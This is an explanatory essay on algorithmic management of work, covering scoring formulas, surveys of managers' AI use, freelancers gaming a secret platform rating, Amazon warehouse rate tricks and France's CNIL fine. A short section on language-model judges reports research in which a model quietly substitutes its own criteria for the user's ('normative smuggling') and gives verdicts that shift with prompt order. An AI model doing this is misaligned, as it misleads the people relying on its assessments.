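# When AI Systems Evaluate Human Work: Whose Values Get Enforced

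## How a score comes to contain a value judgement

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a human manager's job: assigning work, monitoring it, judging it, and rewarding or punishing the people who do it. According to *Algorithmic Management*, a short review of the field, the term dates to 2015, when Min Kyung Lee and colleagues used it to describe how Uber and Lyft managed drivers without employing them. Researchers have since applied it to warehouses, shops, factories and call centres. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, an OECD working paper from February 2025, defines the practice to include software with or without artificial intelligence.

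Scoring work requires some idea of what good work is, and people disagree about that. For example, one customer support agent might spend twenty minutes with a single distressed customer while another closes three routine requests. A manager who prizes throughput and a manager who prizes care will disagree about which agent did better, and both have a case. If software gives one agent 4.8 and the other 5.6, somebody has decided how to weigh throughput against care, though it may be hard to find out who.

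The workplace news site Reworked describes one such desk, at a company that uses AI to analyse every support ticket every day and score employees' dealings with customers. The manager who gives the feedback receives a summary.

### Direction, evaluation and discipline

Most later researchers start from the breakdown in *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), which takes three functions of management from the labour scholar Richard Edwards. Direction means specifying what workers must do, in what order, how fast and how accurately. Evaluation means reviewing the work to correct mistakes, assess performance and identify those who fall short. Discipline means punishing and rewarding workers to make them comply. The paper lists two mechanisms under each function, together called the "6 Rs".

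| Function | Mechanism | What the employer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Restricting | Shows workers only some information, or allows only some actions | Uber hid a passenger's destination until the driver accepted the ride |
| Direction | Recommending | Steers workers towards a preferred choice | A crisis text line moved messages containing "ibuprofen" up the queue, because the word predicted emergencies far better than "suicide" did |
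| Evaluation | Recording | Collects fine-grained data on behaviour, often in real time | Warehouse scanners logged lateness and searches in the wrong bin |
| Evaluation | Rating | Turns data and opinions into a measure of performance, present or future | One company gave each contractor a single "kharma" number |
| Discipline | Replacing | Removes low scorers quickly and brings in others | Ride-hailing platforms deactivated drivers with low passenger ratings |
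| Discipline | Rewarding | Gives high scorers more work, pay or status, sometimes as a game | A sales floor displayed deals as basketball shots |

Kellogg and colleagues draw on labour process theory, which treats the workplace as an ongoing contest between employers who want more from workers and workers who want to keep some autonomy. They therefore describe these systems as "contested instruments of control". The theory is useful for finding harm, and they say openly that it leads them to highlight the negative effects. They also report cases where workers benefited. On one kind of online labour market, clients discriminated against workers from poorer countries until data on the quality of each person's work let those workers prove themselves.

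Evaluation software varies in how much it does alone. *Algorithmic Management* describes a scale that the researcher Alex Wood proposed in 2021: "conditional" systems prompt a human manager to step in, "high" automation runs without one, and "full" automation leaves the manager no way to intervene. Most known examples are conditional, and ride-hailing is a rare case of high automation. So in most workplaces a person still helps decide what a score leads to, and that person's behaviour is part of the evaluation.

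### How common the tools are

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the broadest figures, which come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The OECD gave managers a list of fifteen uses and counted a firm as an adopter if it had at least one. 90% of American firms had adopted algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The gap is much wider for evaluation tools alone, which set targets, reward good performance, sanction poor performance or keep a leaderboard. In the United States 90% of firms had adopted these tools, compared with 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan.

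The OECD attributes the high adoption figures to its broad definition, which counts a firm as an adopter even if it only uses software to draw up the rota or collects data on workers without processing it. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them, most often that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%) or that they could not follow the software's logic (27%). Even so, 60% thought the tools improved their decisions.

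National differences are sharpest for tools that listen in on workers. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, cites the same survey's finding that 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan. The European figure is higher in a survey of working-age people that the JRC, the European Commission's research service, ran in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that 12% of workers in that survey said their employer monitors their calls or emails. The difference might arise because a large employer counts as one firm but has many workers, because the JRC survey covered more countries, or because the questions were worded differently.

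The evidence on managers who ask a chatbot for help with a performance review comes mostly from commercial polls. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* drew on an online poll of 1,342 American managers in June 2025. All had direct reports, were aged 25 or over, and had at least an associate degree and a household income of $75,000 or more. Of these, 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those users, or about 61% of everyone polled, relied on it for decisions about their staff. Among the managers who relied on it this way, 91% used AI to assess performance, 77% to determine promotions and 64% to determine terminations. As shares of everyone polled, the last two figures are 47% and 39%, so the "half" in the title is about right for promotions but high for firings. About a fifth of the managers who used AI for staff decisions said they let it decide without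 human input often or all the time.

It is unclear what managers mean when they say they "use AI to assess performance". Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) pointed out that they might be organising data for a review or asking ChatGPT for a verdict. More recent polls have not resolved the ambiguity. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* (October 2026) reported that 33% of 1,000 managers polled by Headway had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, down from 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. *3 in 5 Managers Use AI To Decide Who Gets Laid Off*, a July 2026 poll by ResumeTemplates.com, found that 59% of managers used AI to help decide layoffs, but it included only managers who already used AI at work and whose companies had more than 500 staff.

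Human resources (HR) departments report more limited use of AI than the managers in the Resume Builder poll. SHRM, the American association for HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 (it gives the sample as both 1,908 and 1,722). Only 39% said their HR function had adopted AI, and recruiting was the most common use. Both surveys could be accurate, because HR departments may not know when managers use chatbots on their own. More than half of the AI-using managers in the Resume Builder poll named ChatGPT as their main tool.

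### Five points where a value enters

**What the employer records.** Ticketing software stores the time at which each ticket opens and closes. The employer has no record that the distressed customer ended the call calmer unless someone decides to collect that information. Without it, the patient agent's twenty minutes look like one ticket and a lot of idle time. Deciding to include data is also a value judgement. In the ResumeTemplates.com poll, a third of the managers who used AI for layoffs had it weigh workers' sick days or medical leave, so illness could count against a worker.

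One value judgement in a score is the choice of proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. *Algorithmic management in a work context*, by Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, notes that call centres use voice analysis to decide whether workers express enough empathy. But a worker can sound warm without solving the customer's problem, and some very helpful workers sound flat. On a support desk, "ticket closed" might stand for "problem solved". That proxy favours quick agents, because a brush-off closes the ticket just as a real fix does. A survey of how customers felt afterwards would probably favour patient agents.

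**How the criteria trade off.** Suppose the employer records both speed and care, each out of ten. The patient agent gets 2 for speed and 9 for care; the quick agent gets 6 and 5. With equal weights they tie at 5.5. Put 60% of the weight on speed and the quick agent wins:

- patient agent: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8
- quick agent: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6

If care gets 60% of the weight instead, the patient agent wins by 6.2 to 5.4. The weights set how much of one good thing the employer will give up for another. An instruction to "value both speed and care" doesn't set that trade-off, so it can't be used to rank these two people. The "kharma" score that Kellogg and colleagues describe combined ratings from managers, peers and clients with compliance on budgets and deadlines. To produce a single number, someone had to decide how much a missed deadline counts against good ratings.

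**Where the pass mark lies.** If speed gets 60% of the weight and the pass mark is 5, the patient agent fails and the quick one passes. If care gets 60% and the pass mark is 6, the results reverse, though neither agent has worked differently. Real thresholds can look just as arbitrary to people who miss them. Care.com, a marketplace for carers and nannies, gave a "CarePros" label to workers who kept a high star rating and answered 75% of messages within 24 hours, and displayed their profiles more prominently. A carer who answered 74% would miss the label but might be just as good with children.

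**What follows from a low score.** A 4.8 can lead to a conversation with a team leader or to the end of a contract. In one warehouse that Kellogg and colleagues discuss, a persistently low score alerted a manager, who redirected the worker; ride-hailing platforms cut the driver off. A harsher consequence does more harm to a worker whose score is wrong, so an employer choosing the consequence is also deciding how many such mistakes to tolerate. Firms seem warier of using scores to punish than to reward. Across the six countries in the OECD data, 23% had tools to reward good performance and 14% had tools to sanction poor performance.

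The order of the five matters because an employer can reweight criteria or lower a pass mark in an afternoon, but can't give weight to a quality that nobody recorded.

### Formulas and language-model judges

The support-desk calculation is a fixed formula, so an agent who can see it can redo the sum and object to a specific part, such as the 60% weight on speed or a 2 that should be a 4. Often the agent cannot see it. Kellogg and colleagues give three reasons for this opacity: employers keep the method secret, most workers lack the technical knowledge to follow it, and even specialists cannot understand some machine-learning systems. The third reason applies to software that derives its weights from past data. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool of this sort after finding that it did not rank applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool's preferences came from ten years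 of résumés in a male-dominated industry, and nobody had written them into a formula.

A language-model judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that is given the text of a piece of work and a rubric, meaning a written list of criteria. It returns a score or picks the better of two pieces, usually with reasons in fluent prose. An attraction for the support desk is that the model can read the whole conversation, including the part where the customer calmed down, which a formula based on timestamps would miss.

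The model must settle what the rubric's words mean. "Empathetic" might mean apologising, listening, or getting the refund through. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model meets a term with several legitimate readings and picks one, bypassing the argument people would normally have about it. They accept that people and institutions do this constantly and that much of it is harmless, but they see three differences. First, models are cheap and always available, so one reading spreads across a huge number of cases. Second, people tend to take a model's answer as final, where they might have argued with a colleague's. Third, a court or a medical body fixes a meaning by a known procedure, under its own name, with a route of appeal. The paper is conceptual and works from illustrations, so it does not measure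 how often the harm occurs. Its taxonomy includes one item that bears directly on scoring, "normative smuggling", in which the model's criteria replace the user's reasons and the result looks neutral.

A language-model judge also lacks a formula's consistency. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which verdicts changed with the order of the answers, the framing of the prompt and other features unrelated to meaning. A model may also pick a winner when the rubric doesn't determine one, a problem that *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines.

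### Who writes the standard

Jarrahi and colleagues point out that algorithmic systems have no purpose of their own, so somebody has to define their objectives. Six main groups can do this. The most obvious is the employer. Customers set part of the standard when their star ratings feed into a worker's score. Vendors do too, because ordinary firms usually buy these systems from outside, with the proxies already built in. The developer of a language model influences the standard through training, which matters when a manager has a chatbot draft someone's rating. Legislatures and courts require some criteria and forbid others. Workers can also shape the standard through a union, a works council (an elected staff body with legal rights, common in Germany) or a profession with its own idea of good practice.

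The value judgement in a score usually comes from several parties. To comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book. Legislators had chosen the law's wording and the district chose ChatGPT, but what counted as depicting a sex act also depended partly on how OpenAI had trained the model. Voters and librarians had no say in that training.

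Four questions help to pull such cases apart, and each case in the sections that follow gets the same four:

1. Who chose the standard?
2. What did the system add to it? An employer may ask for care and end up, by way of a vendor's proxy, with a measure of vocal tone.
3. How did workers and managers respond? People change their behaviour when someone measures it, and the quick agent's three tickets may be quick for exactly that reason.
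4. What did a challenge change? A worker might win a corrected score or an explanation, and the employer might still score the next person in the same way.

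## A freelance platform's secret performance score

Online labour platforms such as Upwork let clients hire freelancers, often in another country, for jobs like building an app or designing a logo. A client choosing between strangers has little to go on except their record on the platform, so a freelancer's rating matters a great deal. Hatim Rahman, a management scholar at Northwestern University, studied what happened when one of the largest platforms, which he calls TalentFinder, stopped explaining how it calculated that rating.

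*The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) draws on more than three years of archival data, Rahman's observations as a registered user, and interviews with both freelancers and the clients who hired them. He later turned the research into a book, *Inside the Invisible Cage*. Katalinić (2025), in a review with the same title, reports that the book draws on 118 interviews.

### How the rating changed

When Rahman joined, freelancers could more or less work out their own ratings. Clients scored each finished project, and the platform gave higher-value projects more weight in the overall rating, according to a blog summary of the research, *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*. For example, a freelancer who got five stars on a $1,000 project and three stars on a $100 one would have a weighted rating of (1,000 × 5 + 100 × 3) / 1,100, or about 4.8, compared with a simple average of 4.

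Almost every freelancer on TalentFinder had close to five stars, so clients couldn't use the ratings to choose between them. In a post for Marxist Sociology, Rahman compares this to searching on Amazon and finding that every product has the same rating. The platform's matching software, which used ratings to suggest freelancers to clients, couldn't distinguish between them either. TalentFinder therefore introduced a new score, kept the criteria secret, and gave far fewer freelancers the top marks.

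Workers saw only their scores, which might go up or down when a project ended. A score could drop even when nothing had visibly gone wrong. One of the highest-rated workers compared the system to a class in which nobody tells the students what their grade depends on. TalentFinder gave workers no way to appeal a score or find out more about it.

Under the old system, clients judged the work and the platform mostly calculated the score, though its choice to weight by project value already favoured clients who spent more. The new score let TalentFinder decide what else counted and change those criteria without telling anybody.

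TalentFinder claims a much smaller role in its terms of service. It "merely" makes the site available, and users are responsible for evaluating one another, according to passages Rahman quotes in Fast Company Middle East's *Algorithms control workers. Here is one example how*. But another clause, quoted in Rahman's 2024 book, *Inside the Invisible Cage*, lets the company remove feedback that conflicts with its business interests and doesn't oblige it to remove anything. TalentFinder can therefore delete a fair review and refuse a freelancer's request to delete an unfair one. None of Rahman's interviewees indicated that they had read these terms.

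Rahman calls the result an "invisible cage", a form of control in which workers can't predict the criteria for success or when those criteria will change. The name plays on the sociologist Max Weber's "iron cage" of bureaucratic rules, which also bind people but which people can usually look up.

### The case for hiding the criteria

TalentFinder had a real problem, and some of the best evidence for it comes from research sympathetic to workers. In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman compare a ride-hailing platform with a freelance platform they call FindWork, which may be TalentFinder. FindWork gave them 200 anonymised records of messages between clients and freelancers, and Rahman also interviewed 59 freelancers and 18 clients.

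Some of these freelancers bargained openly for their ratings. Terry (all the names are pseudonyms) required "a promise of 5 stars and a nice review" before starting work. Alex bid low and told the client that the discount was in exchange for a perfect rating. Lee, who was building an Android app, stopped sending updates and then admitted that 20 hours of work had not produced a good result. When the client threatened a bad rating, Lee refunded eight hours' pay and held back the partial source code until the client posted five stars.

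The next client to look at Lee's profile would have seen a perfect rating for a failed project. This also hurts honest freelancers, because clients can't tell their five-star ratings from Lee's.

Workers can also exploit a formula they understand. Mark was building a computer game for a FindWork client. He waited until the client was pleased with his progress, then suggested that they close the contract, rate each other and carry on under a new one. The client agreed, and Mark could collect several ratings for a single project.

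Whether this helps depends on how the platform does the sum. Suppose Mark earns $900 and five stars for the game, and $300 and three stars for another job:

- If every contract counts equally, his average is 4.0. Splitting the game into three contracts raises it to 4.5.
- If the platform weights contracts by value, as TalentFinder once did, his average is 4.5 whether he splits the game or not.

A freelancer who doesn't know the formula can't tell whether the trick is worth the trouble, so secrecy gives some protection against people like Mark. It does much less to deter Terry and Lee, since anyone can guess that five stars are better than one. It might even make their behaviour more common, because a freelancer who doesn't know how much one bad review hurts has a reason to do whatever it takes to avoid them all.

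TalentFinder changed its criteria and hid them at the same time, so the fall in the number of top scores doesn't show that secrecy worked. The new formula might have spread the scores out even if the company had published it.

A defender of the platform could reply that the score exists to help clients choose, which doesn't require workers to understand it. Rahman agrees about the purpose, saying that helping workers improve is not the platforms' primary goal. But even examiners, who would learn little about candidates if they published the questions in advance, normally publish a syllabus. TalentFinder could similarly have told freelancers which factors count, such as late delivery and repeat business, and kept the weights secret. Some people would still have gamed the score, but some ways of raising it, such as delivering on time, would also have helped clients.

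Rahman's proposals include "episodic transparency", a term that suggests disclosure at intervals. On unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 511* he was tentative about how much platforms should reveal, and said that finding the right level would take experimentation. He also suggested that platforms favour opacity partly because it limits their exposure to lawsuits. That motive deserves less sympathy than the wish to stop workers gaming the score. Platforms that classify workers as independent contractors aren't legally allowed to dictate how they work, and a detailed list of scoring criteria could look like a set of instructions.

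The secrecy also hurt TalentFinder's business. Some freelancers responded by moving clients off the platform, where TalentFinder earned nothing from the work. Others looked for jobs elsewhere, which could weaken its pool of workers in the long run.

### Experimenting and holding back

Freelancers responded to the new score in two main ways. Some experimented with how they worked, hoping to raise it. Others restricted their activity on the platform, for instance by moving clients off it as quickly as possible.

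Rahman found that a freelancer's response depended on how successful they already were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had fallen. Highly rated freelancers who got much of their income from TalentFinder tended to experiment if their score had recently fallen. Otherwise, they tended to restrict their activity to protect it. This makes sense because a freelancer near the top of the scale has little to gain from another rated project and a lot to lose. After an unexplained drop, doing nothing no longer protects the score, and a freelancer who needs the income has to try something. Freelancers who relied less on TalentFinder could look for work elsewhere, though no other platform gave them the same access to clients.

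The published accounts aren't fully consistent. In his post for Marxist Sociology, Rahman writes that dependent workers whose scores had fallen tried to persuade clients to deal with them off the platform, even though TalentFinder could suspend them for it. The blog summary classifies this as restricting activity, and describes highly rated workers in the same position as experimenting. Perhaps the lower-rated workers behaved differently, or some people did both. Either way, the three factors are best read as tendencies in a set of interviews, and can't be used to predict confidently what any one freelancer will do.

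Two FindWork freelancers illustrate each response. Mark split his contracts to raise his rating. A TalentFinder freelancer could try the same thing but would struggle to find out whether it had helped. Zak held back, cancelling a contract after 20 hours of work for a client who seemed inexperienced and unprofessional. Zak gave up the pay because a client who pays nothing can't leave a rating.

### Why a hidden score is different from a published ranking

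Most earlier research on reactivity, the way people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it, dealt with evaluations whose criteria were transparent. Suppose a magazine ranks law schools partly by their students' entrance test scores. A school can climb by admitting more people with high scores, perhaps turning away applicants who would have made better lawyers. The ranking distorts what the school does, but everyone can see how, and critics can argue that the magazine should measure something else. Warehouse workers who know their target rate can likewise aim for it or find ways round it.

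TalentFinder's freelancers felt the same pressure without knowing what to aim at. *Invisible cages*, Rahman's 2019 doctoral thesis, described their behaviour as "superstitious reactivity" because they could never verify whether their actions had contributed to their success.

Freelancers might easily form superstitions about a secret score. If a freelancer accepts only short contracts for a month and the score goes up, the short contracts might be the reason, but an old complaint might also have stopped counting, or the platform might have changed the formula. To find out, the freelancer would have to repeat the test several times while keeping everything else the same, risking real clients and income. Freelancers who thought they had worked out the algorithm found it hard to confirm their theories because the algorithm had since changed or other people's scores behaved differently.

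When an employer publishes its standard, it usually gets more of whatever it rewards, good or bad. TalentFinder kept its criteria hidden, so freelancers directed their effort at what they guessed it rewarded. If the criteria were good, much of their value as an incentive was lost.

Jarrahi and Sutherland are more optimistic about what freelancers can learn. In *Algorithmic Management and Algorithmic Competencies* (2019), they found that Upwork users made sense of the platform's automated features and used that knowledge to work around some of them and keep a degree of professional autonomy. I don't think this contradicts Rahman's findings, because learning how a feature behaves is easier than learning how a score is made. A freelancer who opens a second contract can see straight away that it produces a second rating, but a score that combines several unknown factors arrives later as one number,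 with no explanation. Rahman was surprised that even the most successful and experienced freelancers had no clear advantage in working out how their score was made.

Freelancers who each have to guess how the score works also find it harder to organise, though this is more an inference from Rahman's evidence than something he measured. Workers who object to a published rule can name it and ask for a specific change. On TalentFinder, one freelancer might blame a low score on short contracts and another on slow replies, and neither could prove it. A freelancer who did find something that worked would also have a reason to keep quiet, since clients compare freelancers with one another.

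Workers can still act together when an algorithm is opaque. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier research on food couriers who share theories about the algorithm in online forums and sometimes log off together in protest. This may be easier for couriers than for freelancers, because couriers work in the same city and can agree on a grievance, such as low pay per delivery, without understanding the software. But freelancers do share a worry about their ratings. The University of Bristol's *New international research reveals majority of gig economy workers feel under threat* reports that 67% of 436 gig workers in the UK, and 62% of 430 elsewhere in Europe, agreed that "reputational insecurity" was widespread.

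### Where workers can push back

Cameron and Rahman looked at how workers resisted before, during and after a job. Cameron drove for the ride-hailing platform, which they call RideHail, and did 107 interviews with 63 drivers. On both platforms, workers had the most room to resist before the job began, when the customer couldn't yet rate them, and the least after it ended.

| Stage | Freelancers on FindWork | Drivers on RideHail |
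|---|---|---|
| Before the job | Ask the client to promise a perfect rating | Phone the passenger to judge their mood, then cancel or persuade them to cancel |
| During the job | Split the contract, hold back work, or cancel and return the money | Cancel the ride in the app near the destination, so that the passenger can't rate it |
| After the job | File a dispute | Give a hostile passenger a low rating too, or file a dispute |

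Freelancers started with more freedom than drivers because FindWork let both sides choose whom to work with, while RideHail assigned passengers to drivers and penalised drivers who turned too many down. The type of work also mattered. A software project involves weeks of discussion, so a proposal to restructure the contract can be legitimate and would be hard for a platform to police. A ride is short and routine, so RideHail could define a good one fairly precisely.

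Many of these tactics were possible because clients had little reason to care about the ratings they gave. FindWork didn't hold them accountable, and many never came back after one project. In Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their "Digital Boss"* (2022), Rahman says that a platform that hands control to people without a stake in it will always leave gaps.

Workers often gave up income for a good rating. A driver who cancelled a ride early lost part of the fare and the platform's insurance cover for the rest of the journey. The University of Bristol describes freelancers who made free revisions, or who cancelled the contract and gave the work away when a client seemed unhappy. A Journal of Management Studies summary of another study mentions freelancers who accepted lower pay in exchange for good reviews. A client who sees five stars can't tell how much of the rating came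 from good work and how much from discounts.

Formal complaints were the last resort, and workers on both platforms expected them to fail. Some drivers did better when they had their own evidence. After a passenger asked for a refund, a driver called Andre sent RideHail screenshots from a video showing that he had checked the passenger's name and destination, and RideHail credited him. The video helped because the dispute was about what had happened in the car. A TalentFinder freelancer with an unexplained low score has no such evidence, because nobody can show that a score is wrong without knowing what it is supposed to measure.

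Cameron and Rahman had no internal data from either company, so they couldn't tell whether managers knew about the tactics. Dasgupta and colleagues partly addressed this through 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for 10 food and grocery delivery platforms. They found that managers notice a tactic, decide what it means and choose how to react. Workers exploit gaps that the platforms later close, so their attempts to escape the system help to tighten it.

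Closing the gaps may be harder on a freelance platform, where the work is more varied. But Cameron and Rahman acknowledge that many of the tactics they saw depended on the platforms leaving private messages alone. After they finished collecting data, FindWork began sending automatic reminders not to move conversations elsewhere when people shared contact details before a project. It did not punish people who moved them anyway. Cameron and Rahman note that platforms have to be careful, because too much explicit control could make their contractors look like employees.

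## Warehouse work rates and how workers get round them

Amazon's warehouse workers are employees or agency staff, so the company can tell them exactly how to work and how fast. Many can watch their own score on a screen all day and adjust their work to raise it, whereas TalentFinder's freelancers had to guess what their score rewarded.

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied how Amazon warehouse workers in the United States get round work rates. Over two years, Cheon followed three worker-run online communities and interviewed 16 members for about 80 minutes each. None was a manager, and they had worked at 16 different warehouses in 12 states. Cheon did not observe work inside the warehouses. Many of the people she approached declined, some because of their non-disclosure agreements and some because they suspected she worked for Amazon. The study is therefore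 good evidence of which tactics exist and how workers explain them, but weak evidence of how common they are.

### How scans become a rate

Amazon calls these warehouses fulfilment centres. Every item, shelf, container and workstation in them has a barcode, and so does every worker's badge. A worker scans the badge to log in, and the software can then record each scan under that worker's name. Stowers scan an item and the shelf they put it on, pickers scan the items they fetch for an order, and packers scan what goes into each box. The software calculates two main measures from these scans.

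One measure is the rate, the number of items a worker handles per hour. According to posts in the online communities, the standard for a new picker was just over 200 an hour, and Amazon expected 420 in peak season. Another is the gaps between scans, which American workers call "time off task". Interviewees gave different thresholds for when a gap counts, from two to five minutes, and one said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal.

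The rate counts only completed scans as good work. A picker earns one unit whether the item is a chocolate bar or a popcorn machine. Walking, lifting carefully and checking for damage all take time but add no units. One worker said even the 15-minute breaks counted against the rate, so people had to make up the time later. The time-off-task measure counts a long gap between scans as waste, whether the worker was in the toilet, mopping up a spill or waiting for a conveyor to restart.

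Some tasks, such as restocking workstations or training new colleagues, produce no scans. Unless somebody enters a code for them by hand, the software shows the worker as idle.

### One shift in numbers

Suppose a picker works an eight-hour shift with two 15-minute breaks and a target of 200 items an hour, or 1,600 for the shift. The breaks leave 27,000 seconds of work, or about 16.9 seconds per item, a pace the picker can only just keep up.

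Now suppose one item in ten is heavy or on a high shelf, and the picker spends five extra seconds fetching a step or getting into a safe position to lift. This adds half a second to the average time per item. Later the picker finds a leaking bottle of detergent in the aisle and spends six minutes cleaning it up.

| What the picker does | Items in the shift | Rate per hour | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
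| Takes no precautions | 1,600 | 200 | 100% |
| Takes five extra seconds on one item in ten | 1,554 | 194 | 97% |
| Also stops for six minutes to clean up the spill | 1,533 | 192 | 96% |

One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees had a manager who treated 99.6% of the rate as underperforming unless there was an excuse. To get back to 200 and still lift safely, the picker would have to cut about half a second from each of the other nine items.

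The same precaution lowers a picker's rate more when the target is higher. At 420 items an hour, the picker has less than nine seconds per item, and spending five extra seconds on every tenth item lowers the rate by 6% instead of 3%. So careful lifting lowers a worker's score most in peak season, when people are presumably most tired.

Amazon calls safety its "number one priority" in a statement about its French warehouses, and it may well train workers to lift properly. But a work rate that counts only items does not reward them for lifting that way.

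### What managers can correct

When the software logs a gap in a worker's activity, a manager asks the worker what happened and can then clear the record, give a verbal warning or take the matter further. Workers told Cheon and Erickson that it helped to be on good terms with the manager. One had an hour of work logged as a break but avoided trouble because management knew her, which she put down to luck.

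Managers also have their own numbers to protect. One worker described managers editing their staff's recorded hours so that low throughput wouldn't reflect badly on the managers. This gives reason to doubt that the corrections always make the records more accurate, though the study relies only on workers' accounts.

In the example, a sympathetic manager could excuse the six minutes spent on the spill. The safe lifts are harder to excuse because they never show up as a gap and only make the picker look a little slow all day.

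### The tricks

Workers call their ways round the system "tricks", some of which save time that the official procedure wastes. A stower with ten copies of the same book is supposed to scan a copy, shelve it, scan the shelf and start again. One interviewee scanned a single copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelved all ten together. He said this made the software record him as stowing very fast. In a sense he was, because the time he spends shelving the pile still passes before his next scan, so his hourly rate rises only to the extent that he really saves time. But if he miscounts, Amazon's stock records will be wrong.

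Another worker, who had a printer on her cart, printed the barcodes for items and locations and scanned them where she stood instead of walking to each one. She also balanced her rate by choosing what to process first. Processing a large batch of chocolate bars early left her time for the popcorn machines.

Other tricks leave the work to somebody else. A picker who gets a route with long walks between items can log out of the scanner for five minutes. The software gives the route to another picker, and the first picker logs back in and probably gets a better route. The warehouse gains nothing from this, because someone still has to walk the long route.

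A third group of tricks gives workers more rest. Pickers open a menu screen before going to the toilet, because time on that screen doesn't count towards the gap since the last scan. Some prepare two items so that each needs only one last scan, then scan one as the break starts and the other when they return. Two stowers at neighbouring stations can cover for each other. When one has been away for two or three minutes, the other walks over and stows an item under the absent friend's login. Workers also sit on cases of water, because the workstations have no chairs.

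### Whether the tricks change the standard

Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks as "work games", a term from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory and published a study of it in 1979. The machine operators there earned a bonus for beating their quota and turned this into a game they called "making out". Burawoy became absorbed in it and worked harder than he would have for the extra money alone. He concluded that the game made the job bearable and also led workers to consent to it, because they couldn't play the game and dispute its rules at the same time.

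Cheon and Erickson argue that Amazon's workers resist and consent at once, and they sort the workers' tactics into three kinds. In "active consenting-resistance", workers accept the goal of a high rate and exploit flaws in the tracking to reach it. In "passive consenting-resistance", they quietly break a rule, for instance by sitting down, while keeping up their rate. In "non-consenting resistance", they avoid the work altogether, for example by using a fake GPS location to clock in before they arrive.

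The argument fits the ten books well, because the stower enjoys beating the system and Amazon gets its books on the shelf sooner. It fits the swapped route badly, because Amazon gets no extra work out of it, and the menu screen even worse, because Amazon gets less. Cheon and Erickson put timed toilet trips in the same "active" group as tricks that raise the pick rate, but the toilet trips let workers take back a few minutes' rest from their employer.

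The claim about consent is also weaker here than in Burawoy's factory. Cheon and Erickson reason that workers consent because they could choose not to use the tricks. But a worker who gives up the tricks still has to make the rate or risk a warning or dismissal, whereas Burawoy's operators stood to earn a bonus. The woman with the printer said she used tricks because she was worried about her rate, which sounds more like fear than absorption. The stower with the ten books described his method proudly, so the interviews show both motives. To show that tricks keep people committed to the job, the researchers would have needed to compare workers who use them with workers who don't.

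Whatever the motive, a trick changes only the worker's score. The rate still counts a popcorn machine as one item. One interviewee wanted Amazon to reward people for handling large and awkward items, a change to the standard that no trick can bring about. Tricks might even help keep the standard in place, because when a picker reaches 200 by avoiding the long routes, the recorded result is evidence that people can reach 200. Cheon and Erickson thought Amazon was unlikely to clamp down on the tricks they published, because most of them help keep productivity high.

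They found little sign of workers acting together against the metrics. They suggest this may be because the software measures each person separately and because Amazon works hard to stop its staff from organising.

### The French decision

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected two Amazon warehouses in November 2019 after press reports about the company's practices. In December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the group's large French warehouses, €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) sets out the reasons, most of which concern two requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A company that relies on its "legitimate interest" to process personal data must show that the interest outweighs the intrusion. It must also limit the data to what its purpose requires.

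The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business, including its high performance targets, could justify tracking work with scanners. But it condemned three indicators and how long Amazon kept the data.

The "stow machine gun" indicator flagged an error when a stower scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The CNIL objected that this monitored workers to the nearest second. Amazon replied that the indicator protected quality and safety, because people who stow too fast don't inspect the item or adopt a good posture. Amazon's point is fair, since this was the only one of the three indicators that discouraged haste. It might also have caught a stower scanning the same book ten times in quick succession. Amazon nevertheless promised to drop it.

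**"Idle time"** flagged any scanner that went unused for ten minutes or more. The CNIL said workers might have to justify every interruption. Amazon replied that the indicator helped it find safety problems and faults in the supply chain, and promised to raise the threshold to 30 minutes. But according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal analysis of the decision, Amazon also told the regulator that idle time could mean an employee needed support or was taking excessive unauthorised breaks.

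The "latency under ten minutes" indicator recorded gaps of one to ten minutes. Amazon used it around breaks and at the start and end of shifts, and argued that supervisors couldn't personally check whether thousands of people were at their stations. The CNIL replied that the company already had plenty of real-time data for managing quality and safety.

Amazon kept all the scanner data and the resulting statistics on each worker for 31 days, and used them to assess employees every week, plan shifts and choose whom to train. The CNIL thought weekly totals were enough for these purposes. Amazon offered to cut the retention period to seven days.

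Because performance was assessed weekly, a trick that raised a worker's rate one week could count against them the next. Wolters Kluwer reports that Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to workers who built up too much idle time, or whose performance fell by more than 10% from one week to the next. A picker who reached 220 items an hour by swapping routes, then 195 the following week without swapping, would have dropped by 11% and met the condition for a letter, while a colleague who picked 195 in both weeks would not have received one on that ground.

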